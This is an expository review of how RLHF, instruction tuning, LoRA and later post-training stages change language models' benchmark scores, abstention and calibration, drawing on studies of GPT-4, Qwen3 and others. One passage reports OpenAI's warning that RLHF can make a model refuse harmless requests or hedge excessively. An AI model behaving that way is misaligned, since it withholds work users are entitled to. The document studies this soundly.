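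Bai and colleagues measured average accuracy across model sizes on MMLU, HellaSwag, TriviaQA, Lambada and three sets of multiple-choice science questions (OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge). RLHF lowered average accuracy for small models, which they described as a severe alignment tax. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, it raised zero-shot accuracy and left few-shot accuracy about the same. As with FLAN, much of the apparent benefit of training disappeared when the prompt included examples.

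TriviaQA was the only test on which the large models did not gain. Unlike the five multiple-choice tests, it gives the model no options to choose from, so a lower score could mean that the model recalls fewer facts or that it words them differently. Bai and colleagues note a general problem that would fit the second explanation. Reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on fewer wordings, so every answer that a rigid test format accepts may become improbable. They saw this in a test of gender bias, where the RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the others to complete phrases such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. They did not investigate whether it also happened on TriviaQA.

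The small models were at a disadvantage in this experiment for reasons other than their size. Crowdworkers had mostly talked to 52-billion-parameter models, so their feedback was on replies that a small model would rarely write. Bai and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the small models' losses. The prompts also listed the answer options, which helped large models and hurt small ones. This explains sudden jumps in some of the curves. It explains less well the gap between an assistant and its base model, because both were given the same list.

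RLHF also lowered scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, for small models and raised them for large ones, even though the feedback included hardly any code. For the 52-billion-parameter models, the researchers tried ten combinations of the settings that control how varied the output is and picked the best for each model. The RLHF model still scored higher, whether each model had one attempt per problem or a hundred. But the base code model did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt included a couple of code examples, so RLHF seems to have brought out programming ability that was already there.

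Bai and colleagues asked whether alignment training compromises a large model's abilities and answered with "an almost-categorical no". Their benchmarks support a narrower claim, because they did not include SQuADv2, DROP or translation, where OpenAI's PPO models had lost the most. On HellaSwag, the main test that the two studies share, OpenAI's largest model lost about 3 points after PPO, whereas Anthropic's large models improved. A stronger KL penalty is unlikely to explain Anthropic's better result, because its coefficient was 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's, unless the two companies' rewards were on very different scales. The starting models, the feedback and the learning rates also differed, and neither study varied all of these.

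### Reading scores fall as reward rises

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) did find losses on reading and translation in an experiment with openly available models. The researchers worked mainly with OpenLLaMA-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters. They first tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They then used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler substitute for PPO. In this method, the model writes several replies to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the model trains on the highest-scoring reply as if it were a supplied example answer. The improved model then repeats the process with a new batch of prompts.

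The researchers tested the model throughout this training and plotted its scores against its reward. Scores for reading comprehension (F1 on SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation (BLEU on the WMT 2014 test) kept falling as the reward rose. Accuracy on a group of four multiple-choice tests rose at first and then fell. Lin and colleagues label this group commonsense questions, although one of the tests, RACE, uses reading-comprehension questions from school exams.

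Scores on the tests that use F1 and BLEU, which both penalise extra words, declined from the start. Preference training often makes replies longer, so some of this early decline could be a change of style. Longer replies affect multiple-choice accuracy less, so its later decline is harder to explain without some loss of skill. Counting the words in each reply, or having people mark the replies again, would help show how much of the decline in reading scores was a loss of skill.

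The tax reported in these curves also leaves out any points the model gained or lost during ShareGPT tuning, because Lin and colleagues compared each RLHF model with the ShareGPT-tuned model it started from. OpenAI had instead compared its assistants with GPT-3 itself.

The researchers tried several ways to limit the losses, including stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters, and training only a small set of added parameters. All of them preserved benchmark scores but lowered the reward. Averaging the parameters of the models before and after RLHF generally gave the best trade-off. The researchers also applied a refined version of this averaging to Zephyr-7B-β, an assistant that other developers had trained with DPO. It raised reading F1 from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2 BLEU and commonsense accuracy from 66.3% to 66.6%. These gains are modest, but they suggest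 that DPO had lowered this larger model's reading and translation scores.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Instruction tuning normally adjusts all of a model's parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix W of the model's parameters, the tuned model uses

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, meaning that B has eight columns and A eight rows, the addition has only 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% as many.

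Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, compared the two methods on base models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, mostly from Meta's Llama 2 family. Their tuning datasets ranged from 1,000 to 326,000 examples. They considered multiple-choice tests unreliable for language models, so they had the tuned models write free-form answers to 800 varied instructions. GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers from 1 to 5 on factuality, helpfulness and three other qualities, and human experts also judged answers.

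Models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples gave more factual answers than models with all their parameters trained on 326,000. The same was true in medicine, where a LoRA model trained on 1,000 general examples beat a fully tuned model trained on 52,000 medical ones. Training LoRA models on more examples barely changed their scores. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that LoRA relies on the base model's existing knowledge and that full fine-tuning degrades that knowledge.

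To look for the mechanism, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token that the tuned model chose next. LoRA models nearly always chose tokens that the base model also favoured. The differences were concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence, which suggests that LoRA mostly taught the model how to begin. Full fine-tuning changed the choice of tokens throughout the sentence. With either method, larger models differed less from their base models, which is consistent with the smaller losses that FLAN and Anthropic's experiments found in large models.

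When a fully tuned model made something up, the wrong words often came from a training example on a similar topic. Long training answers made the problem worse, since the model copied their length even when it lacked the facts to fill it. Ghosh and colleagues tuned another model on simplified versions of the same answers, and it tended to write shorter replies with fewer made-up details. So some of the loss of factual accuracy seems to come from writing overly long replies, and a benchmark that asks for a name or a date might not detect that loss.

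Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate and three passes through the data for both methods, which weakens the comparison. A rate that suits a small adapter can be too high when every parameter is updated, so a lower rate might have reduced the damage to the fully tuned models. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that adapters also have a drawback, since using LoRA during RLHF protected benchmark scores but the model gained less reward. A fair test would compare the two methods at the same level of helpfulness.

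### Supplied answers and the model's own

Many of the recipes above differ in who writes the answers that the model learns from. In instruction tuning, it is usually a person or another model. In PPO and rejection sampling, the model writes them itself and the reward model selects among them. Learning from its own answers might be expected to change a model less. Suppose the model gives a reply with probability p, and the reward model picks the best of n replies. That reply can win only if it appears among the n, which happens with probability at most n × p. In one round of training on the winners, the target probability of any reply is therefore at most n times its previous probability. Training on ChatGPT transcripts has no such limit, because they may contain sentences that the base model would almost never have written.

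With eight replies per prompt, the limit on a reply's target probability rises from 8 times the original after one round to 512 times after three. Like OpenAI's KL penalty, the limit applies only to replies to the training prompts. Lin and colleagues' model learned from its own replies in the second stage, but its reading scores still fell.

The measurements give some support to the idea that models lose less when they learn from their own answers. In Ghosh and colleagues' token analysis, assistants trained with RLHF resembled the LoRA models more than the fully tuned ones, so their choices had stayed closer to the base model's. Bai and colleagues' large models, which had learned mainly from their own replies, lost little on most tests. But learning from its own answers isn't enough to prevent a model's losses, since OpenAI's PPO models lost more than its SFT models on SQuADv2, DROP and translation.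 It also isn't the only way to keep losses small. Lin and colleagues found that DPO, which learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, caused smaller losses than the other RLHF methods they tried.

None of these studies isolates the effect of who wrote the training answers. That would take two copies of one base model, trained on the same prompts until they were equally good at the new task, one on supplied answers and the other by reinforcement learning on its own answers. If one copy learned more, a difference in their old skills might only reflect how much each had changed.

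### From controlled experiments to current assistants

Testing the same model before and after training shows that training changed the score, which can't be shown by comparing assistants from different developers. Lin and colleagues' results are especially persuasive because reading and translation scores kept falling as training continued. It is less certain what changed inside the model. Askell and colleagues lowered programming scores with a prompt alone, without changing any parameters, and FLAN's base model gained nearly all the trivia points that tuning had seemed to add when it was given ten examples in its prompt. Experiments therefore need to vary the test prompt as well as the training before researchers can attribute a drop to forgetting.

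Bai and colleagues warned that research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. The losses in a 3-billion-parameter model do not reliably predict the size of the losses in an assistant hundreds of times larger. But a large model will not necessarily avoid losses, since OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model lost more under PPO than its smaller ones did.

Narrow training data may also exaggerate the losses. Lin and colleagues took their RLHF prompts from conversations about everyday help and harmful requests, which give a model little practice in picking a short answer out of a passage. Developers now train on much broader mixtures. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, scores on unseen tasks generally rose as they added types of task to the tuning data, and had not levelled off at seven types. Ghosh and colleagues found that Meta's own assistant version of the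 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 outscored every version they tuned, which they attributed to Meta's use of RLHF or to its larger and better tuning data.

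## Developers' own before-and-after figures, including exams

Developers' reports on new models sometimes include scores from before and after RLHF or another stage of post-training. These scores come from widely used models that are stronger than those in the experiments above. But developers choose which tests to report, and they often test the base model and the assistant on different sets of benchmarks.

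### GPT-4 on 28 exams

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the GPT-4 base model with the assistant OpenAI trained from it with RLHF, using the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The exams ranged from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, to a wine theory test for sommeliers. The base model averaged 73.7% and the assistant 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam performance comes mainly from pretraining and that RLHF does not significantly affect it.

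The average hardly changed because rises and falls cancelled out. The assistant scored higher than the base model on 13 exams and lower on 15, and the typical change in either direction was 5.5 points. The table gives the four largest rises and the four largest falls. OpenAI separately lists the number of questions in each exam, so the percentages can be converted into numbers of correct answers.

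| Exam | Questions | Base model | Assistant | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics competition) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +3 |
| US National Chemistry Olympiad, local section | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% | +7 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | +4 |
| AP Macroeconomics | 30 | 83.3% | 76.7% | −2 |
| SAT Writing | 44 | 90.9% | 84.1% | −3 |
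| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% | −4 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |

The 9-point fall on AP (Advanced Placement) Calculus BC, an exam for a college-level course taught in US high schools, amounts to four of 45 questions. Two equally good models rarely get exactly the same questions right, so a gap of four can easily arise by chance. If there were 12 questions that only one model got right, and each model was equally likely to be the one, a split of 8 to 4 or wider in either direction would happen about 39% of the time. The real number of such questions is unknown because OpenAI did not publish the answers to individual questions.

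The other mathematics tests don't suggest a general loss either. The assistant also did worse on SAT Math and the AMC 10, but better on the AMC 12 and GRE Quantitative. Over all five mathematics tests, the base model got 118 of 193 questions right and the assistant 117. In chemistry, the assistant did better on both exams, getting 81 of 120 questions right, up from the base model's 66. That looks more like a real gain, although some pattern is likely to appear by chance among 28 results.

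The drop that is hardest to attribute to chance is a small one, from 77.9% to 74.7% on a medical self-assessment test with 1,080 questions, or 34 fewer correct answers. If the two models disagreed on 300 questions, chance would typically produce a gap of about 17, so 34 would be two standard deviations. If they disagreed on fewer, chance would be an even less likely explanation.

OpenAI's average gives the AMC 12, with 25 questions, as much weight as those 1,080 questions. Counting every question equally, the base model got 2,604 of 3,338 right (78.0%) and the assistant got 2,597 (77.8%). If the two models disagreed on 500 questions, an overall loss of more than about 1.5 points would be unlikely. This is good evidence that RLHF did not broadly damage GPT-4's exam performance, though it could still have caused a loss in one subject or on one kind of question.

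The prompt format also matters to the comparison. OpenAI laid out the test as an answer key, a document that a base model can simply continue. It gave several solved problems with explanations, then the new question, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because it had posed them as instructions, which would probably have favoured the assistant.

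On most exams, a program took the assistant's answer letter from its explanation. On others, including both chemistry exams and the GRE, the assistant chose a letter in a separate step after the explanation. OpenAI discovered this mismatch in its code after the tests and expected it to make little difference. It did not specify which method it had used for the base model, so a difference in marking could have contributed to the chemistry gain.

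### Exam scores from the assistant, benchmark scores from the base model

The exam results at the front of OpenAI's GPT-4 report, such as a simulated bar exam score around the 90th percentile, came from the RLHF model. The standard benchmark scores, including 86.4% on MMLU, 95.3% on HellaSwag and an F1 of 80.9 on DROP, came from the base model, with solved examples in most of the prompts. OpenAI states this in the text and a footnote, but the tables label both models "GPT-4".

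OpenAI gave no RLHF scores for HellaSwag or DROP, two of the tests on which PPO had lowered GPT-3's scores a year earlier. Its conclusion that RLHF has little effect is therefore based on multiple-choice exams. These exams don't penalise wordy answers or require the model to extract a short phrase from a passage, so they would not show some of the losses OpenAI had found in InstructGPT.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on *TruthfulQA* before and after RLHF. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at choosing true statements over popular myths, while the RLHF model was much better. The same report shows that post-training made GPT-4's confidence a much poorer predictor of its accuracy on MMLU questions.

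### Losses between the stages of Qwen3

More recent assistants go through several rounds of post-training, and a later round can undo some of an earlier one's gains. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Yang, Li and colleagues at Alibaba describe four stages. In the first, they tuned the base model on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science. In the second, they used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems whose answers a program could check.

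The third stage was another round of instruction tuning, which taught the model both to reason at length before answering (thinking mode) and to answer directly (non-thinking mode). The fourth stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, keeping to a format and using software tools. Some rewards came from rule-based checks and others from a reward model, as in RLHF.

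Yang and colleagues tested their 32-billion-parameter model after each of the last three stages. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Test | Thinking, after stage 2 | Thinking, after stage 3 | Thinking, after stage 4 | Non-thinking, after stage 3 | Non-thinking, after stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
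| MMLU-Redux (a corrected MMLU) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| IFEval (obeying explicit instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard (quality of open-ended answers) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |

In thinking mode, the model lost 2.4 points on AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench over the last two training stages, but gained 12 points on following instructions. Yang and colleagues conjecture that training on a broader range of tasks weakened its specialised ability to solve complex problems. They accepted the loss to make the assistant more versatile.

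AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but Yang and colleagues had the model attempt each one 64 times and averaged the results. With 1,920 attempts, randomness in the replies gives each score a standard error of at most 0.9 points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of at most 1.2. The fall of 2.4 points is at least twice that, so it probably reflects a real change on these problems. It is less certain that the model would do worse on other competition problems, because all the attempts used the same 30.

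Yang and colleagues had tried to prevent such a loss. They had the stage 2 model write solutions to the stage 1 problems, then used a filtered selection of these as the thinking examples in stage 3. The AIME score still fell by 1.9 points. This is another case in which training a model partly on its own answers did not fully protect its earlier skills, although the non-thinking examples in stage 3 came from a separate, curated collection.

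Stage 4, the last stage, raised the non-thinking AIME score by 2.5 points and lowered the thinking score by 0.5. This is evidence against the idea that the stage erased mathematical knowledge, since both scores should have fallen if the model had forgotten methods or facts. The model may instead have become slightly worse at sustaining a long chain of reasoning, or it may have stopped sooner. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues found that their largest model scored higher on four benchmarks the more tokens they let it use for reasoning. The stage-by-stage table doesn't include reply lengths, which would help test whether the model stopped sooner.

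### Large gains can conceal a later loss

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems can raise scores by much more than the losses in Qwen3. During stage 2, the AIME 2024 score of the largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, rose from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 training steps. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) describes reinforcement learning applied directly to a 32-billion-parameter base model. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 2.08% to 37.08%, and its replies grew longer.

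Comparing only the base model with the finished assistant would therefore probably show a large improvement on AIME and miss the later decline. It can also miss an early loss that a later stage reverses. On BFCL, which tests the use of software tools, the Qwen3 model fell from 69.0 to 68.4 in stage 3 and then rose to 70.3.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores without enabling it to solve new problems. Yang and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned from a larger model's answers and trained it further with reinforcement learning. Its average on AIME 2024 rose from 55.0 to 67.6, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90.0%. It had become more reliable at problems it could already solve some of the time. *An Empirical Study* reports a similar pattern, in which words that mark reflection and checking appeared in the base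 model's replies before training and became more common during it.

Developers who publish stage-by-stage scores may also have used some of those scores to choose the model. *Tulu 3* (2024) documents an open recipe of instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable problems. At 8 billion parameters, the last stage raised scores on IFEval and two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K. But the researchers tested the model every 100 training steps and kept the version with the best overall performance on MATH and IFEval, so the reported gains on those two tests partly reflect that selection.

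If ten versions of a model are equally good, and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will on average be 1.5 points too high. Picking the highest-scoring version can therefore make a small loss look like no change. GSM8K was not used to pick the 8-billion-parameter model, so the rise in the model's GSM8K score is somewhat better evidence of improvement.

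One safeguard is to keep some benchmarks out of development. The developers of OLMo 2, an openly documented model that follows the Tülu 3 recipe, divided the tests for its assistant version into a development set and an unseen set (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). A drop only in the unseen set would suggest that they had tuned their recipe to the other tests.

### Declining to answer

Post-training can lower a model's score on a factual test without reducing its knowledge. On a test such as TriviaQA, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so guessing can only raise the score. Developers generally want an assistant to guess less, because a user may believe an invented answer. An assistant that guesses less loses points that a base model earns from lucky guesses.

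Suppose a base model answers 1,000 trivia questions. It is fairly sure of its answers to 500 of them and gets 80% of those right. It has only a vague idea of the answers to the other 500 and gets 20% right. One assistant made from it answers the first 500 just as well but declines to answer the rest. Another always answers but has forgotten 100 of the facts the base model knew.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Right, as a share of answers given |
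|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 500 | 500 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Assistant that declines when unsure | 400 | 100 | 500 | 40% | 80% |
| Assistant that has forgotten facts | 400 | 600 | 0 | 40% | 40% |

Both assistants lose 10 points of accuracy, but the one that declines some questions gives a user 100 wrong answers and the other gives 600. Reporting only accuracy hides this difference, which would be visible from the shares of right, wrong and declined answers.

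Whether declining is worth the lost points depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs k points, then an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

and declining earns 0. Answering is better when p is greater than k / (1 + k). With k = 0, as in ordinary accuracy, a model should always guess. With k = 1, it should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. In the example, the uncertain answers have a 20% chance of being right, so the assistant that declines beats the base model as soon as a wrong answer costs more than a quarter of a point.

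To find out whether a real drop comes from declining to answer, testers can tell the assistant to give its best guess every time. If the score returns to the base model's level, the assistant still had the facts. Likelihood scoring also removes the option of declining. Half of SQuADv2's questions call for abstaining, so training that makes a model more cautious could raise its SQuADv2 score while lowering its TriviaQA score.

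In OpenAI's exam tests, models sometimes lost marks by declining to guess. The text-only models received a placeholder instead of each picture, and on AP Statistics they often replied that nobody could determine the answer without the graph. That is reasonable to tell a user, but it scores 0, while a guess would sometimes have been right. RLHF still caused no visible loss on this exam, where GPT-4's assistant got 25 of the 40 questions right and the base model got 24. OpenAI also warns in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that RLHF can make a model too cautious, so that it refuses harmless requests or hedges excessively.

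Qwen3's developers used an in-house test, CounterFactQA, to measure whether the model notices that a question rests on something untrue instead of inventing an answer. In thinking mode, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 50.4 after stage 2 to 61.3 after stage 3 and 68.1 after stage 4. Over the same stages, its score on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by half a point. These results do not show whether the model also began to decline questions it could have answered. Yang and colleagues did not include a test that would show this, such as TriviaQA with the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers listed.

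### Different tests for the base model and the assistant

A report can show a regression only if the developer gives the base model and the assistant the same test. Yang and colleagues tested their base models on 15 benchmarks and their assistants on 23, with three in common: MMLU-Redux, MMMLU and INCLUDE.

| Subject | Base model's tests | Assistant's tests |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | MMLU, MMLU-Pro, MMLU-Redux, BBH, SuperGPQA | MMLU-Redux, GPQA-Diamond, C-Eval, LiveBench |
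| Mathematics, science and logic | GPQA, GSM8K, MATH | MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, ZebraLogic, AutoLogi |
| Programming and tools | EvalPlus, MultiPL-E, MBPP, CRUX-O | BFCL, LiveCodeBench, Codeforces |
| Languages other than English | MGSM, MMMLU, INCLUDE | MMMLU, INCLUDE, Multi-IF, MT-AIME2024, PolyMath, MLogiQA |
| Instructions and writing | none | IFEval, Arena-Hard, AlignBench, Creative Writing, WritingBench |

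Developers have good reasons to test base models and assistants differently. A base model isn't meant to follow instructions, so its developers would learn little from a low IFEval score. Some older tests have become too easy to be useful for measuring a strong assistant; the largest Qwen3 base model already scores 94.39 on GSM8K. But neither list includes SQuADv2, DROP, HellaSwag, TriviaQA or a WMT translation test, so the losses that OpenAI found in 2022 could recur without showing up in these results. Neither list includes any other translation test, even though Yang and colleagues increased the share of translation tasks in the stage 3 training data.

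Scores on the three shared benchmarks can be compared before and after assistant training, although the test conditions changed. Yang and colleagues gave the base models five solved examples and no room for reasoning. They mention no solved examples when describing the assistants' tests on these benchmarks. The assistants' words were chosen partly at random, and on MMMLU and INCLUDE they answered only a tenth of the questions. MMMLU is a version of MMLU in 14 languages, and INCLUDE tests regional knowledge in 44 languages. The table shows the base score followed by the assistant's, with Qwen3 in non-thinking mode. It also includes other developers' models that Yang and colleagues used for comparison.

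| Model | MMLU-Redux | MMMLU | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 235B | 87.40 → 89.2 | 86.70 → 79.8 | 73.46 → 75.6 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 83.41 → 85.7 | 83.83 → 76.5 | 67.87 → 70.9 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 76.17 → 79.5 | 75.72 → 66.9 | 59.40 → 62.5 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 51.26 → 44.6 | 50.16 → 37.1 | 34.26 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 83.91 → 86.8 | 84.40 → 76.9 | 69.05 → 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.14 → 89.1 | 85.88 → 81.1 | 75.17 → 76.7 |
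| Gemma 3, 27B | 76.53 → 82.6 | 77.62 → 76.1 | 68.94 → 71.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.05 → 91.8 | 83.09 → 82.5 | 73.47 → 80.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.09 → 86.3 | 74.83 → 77.5 | 68.09 → 74.1 |

On MMLU-Redux, every assistant except the smallest Qwen3 scores higher than its base model. On MMMLU, all four Qwen3 assistants in the table score at least 6.9 points lower, and the other four sizes show the same pattern. Using a tenth of the questions is unlikely to explain these drops, because even with only 2,000 questions, the standard error of a score around 80 would be about 0.9 points.

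The change in test conditions may explain some of the fall, since DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3 also lost points on MMMLU. It can't easily explain all of it, because Llama 4 Maverick lost only 0.6 points and Scout gained 2.7. The Qwen assistants either know less in these languages than their base models did or respond worse to this way of asking questions. Their INCLUDE scores rise for most sizes, which makes a general loss of foreign-language ability less likely.

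Letting the assistants reason recovers much of the difference. In thinking mode, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scores 74.4 on MMMLU, close to its base model's 75.72. The 32-billion-parameter model scores 80.6, still 3.2 points below its base model. Reasoning can also help an assistant answer questions that its base model would have got wrong, so a recovered score doesn't prove that the assistant can still answer every question its base model got right. Testing both models on the same questions with the same five examples would check this directly. The stage-by-stage table leaves out MMMLU, so it doesn't show when the score fell.

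The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, loses 6.7 points on MMLU-Redux in non-thinking mode, while the larger models gain. This resembles the losses that Wei and colleagues and Bai and colleagues found in small models. However, only the largest dense model, with 32 billion parameters, and the largest mixture-of-experts model, with 235 billion, went through all four stages of post-training. The smaller models learned from those two models' answers and output probabilities, so they differ in training as well as size.

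Several tests have similar names but use different sets of questions. GPQA-Diamond is a selection from GPQA, for example, and MATH-500 is a selection from MATH. Reports also list results for base models and assistants separately. *Olmo 3* (2025), for instance, presents its main results in separate sections for the base model, the reasoning assistant and the ordinary assistant.

Outsiders can fill the gap for open models by downloading both versions and testing them the same way. They usually can't do that for closed models, whose developers rarely release the base version or its scores. Yang and colleagues compare their assistants with GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they compare their base models only with other open ones. OpenAI published some base scores for GPT-4 in 2023, but in the system card, its account of the model's risks, it deliberately compared two versions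 of GPT-4 with each other and not with the base model.

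## Calibration: measured confidence before and after training

Post-training can leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged and still make its confidence less useful, as happened with GPT-4. Reliable confidence tells a user which answers to accept and which to check, but a figure of 95% is little help when it comes with nearly every answer and a quarter of those answers are wrong.

Researchers measure two kinds of confidence. Computed confidence comes from the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, or from how often it gives the same answer over repeated attempts. Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "80%" or "highly likely". An assistant can be badly calibrated on one and reasonably calibrated on the other.

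### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence and, in each bin, compares the average confidence with the share of answers that are right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_m is the number in bin m, and acc_m and conf_m are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. The sum runs over all bins.

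Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions before and after post-training, with these results.

| Stage | Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 88% | 50 | 44 | 88% | 0.00 |
| Before | 60% | 50 | 29 | 58% | 0.02 |
| After | 95% | 80 | 60 | 75% | 0.20 |
| After | 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0.05 |

- ECE before = 0.5 × 0.00 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01
- ECE after = 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.17

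The model gets 73 questions right both before and after training, so its accuracy score would not change. But a user who accepts every answer with at least 80% confidence would accept 50 answers before training, 6 of them wrong, and 80 answers afterwards, 20 of them wrong.

On only 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model with the first pair of confidence levels would typically score about 0.05 by chance, so the 0.01 here is lucky. The 0.17 is too large to be due to chance.

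ECE doesn't measure whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If the model in the example gave 73% confidence to every answer, its ECE would be 0, but the scores wouldn't help a user decide which answers to check. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50%. Many researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

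*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) computes expected calibration error (ECE) using ten bins of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Differences in ECE within one study are therefore more informative than differences between the two studies.

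### GPT-4's calibration plot

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI plotted confidence against accuracy for the base model and the assistant on the same subset of MMLU. Confidence was the probability each model gave to A, B, C or D. The base model's results lay close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. The assistant's were clearly off it, with an ECE of 0.074.

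An error of 0.074 may understate the miscalibration on the answers the assistant would choose, because the plot includes all four options for each question, and most of those are wrong answers with a low probability. Suppose an assistant gives its top option 95%, divides the rest equally among the other three, and is right 80% of the time. The top option's probability is 15 points too high, and the other three are too low by a combined 15 points. The average gap over four options is 30/4, or 7.5 points. If OpenAI calculated ECE from the same bins as the plot, its 0.074 could correspond to an error of about 0.15 on the chosen answers.

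OpenAI labelled the second model "ppo" and gave no result for an instruction-tuned model without RLHF, so the plot shows the effect of post-training as a whole but not which stage caused it. The plot also covers only one pair of models and one multiple-choice test.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Pretraining penalises miscalibration directly. For each token, the model's loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a certain kind of passage has two possible next tokens, and the model gives 80% probability to one that occurs 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.78. If it gave that token 60%, the loss would fall to 0.67, the lowest possible value, so training pushes the model toward 60%.

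This argument is about tokens, but different tokens can express the same answer, as in "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are well calibrated over meanings too. To measure a model's confidence in a meaning, one can ask it the same question many times and group the answers by meaning. If seven answers in ten mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. The researchers explain the result with a theory that links calibration to how close a model is to minimising its loss. They tested only this sampling-based confidence and warn that other kinds may behave differently.

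Calibration over meanings also differs from accuracy. If a model's most common answer is always right but makes up only 60% of its samples, the model has perfect accuracy and a calibration error of 0.4.

A base model's calibration depends on the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on MMLU and several other tests, including TruthfulQA, when the prompt labeled the options with letters and the model answered with a letter. Calibration generally improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because even the largest model was biased against that option. A fair comparison between a base model and the assistant trained from it therefore needs a format that both can use.

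A calibrated model can still give many wrong answers, because it can answer even when it correctly estimates only a 20% chance of being right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that pretraining produces some errors even if the training text contains none, and that post-training often fails to remove them because most benchmarks reward guessing.

### How RLHF can sharpen probabilities

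RLHF replaces the pretraining loss with a reward. For a single prompt, leaving out any pretraining term, the objective is to maximise

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log (π(y) / π_ref(y))]

over all possible answers y, where π is the model in training, π_ref the reference model, r the reward and β the weight of the KL penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same for every answer:

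r(y) − β log (π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β = constant

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best possible model multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescales.

Suppose the reference model gives one answer 70% and all the others 30% between them, and the first answer's reward is higher by 2β. Its advantage in scaled reward, r/β, is then 2. The odds of the first answer rise from 70:30, or 2.3, by a factor of e², or 7.4, to about 17. Its probability becomes

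0.7 × e² / (0.7 × e² + 0.3) ≈ 0.95

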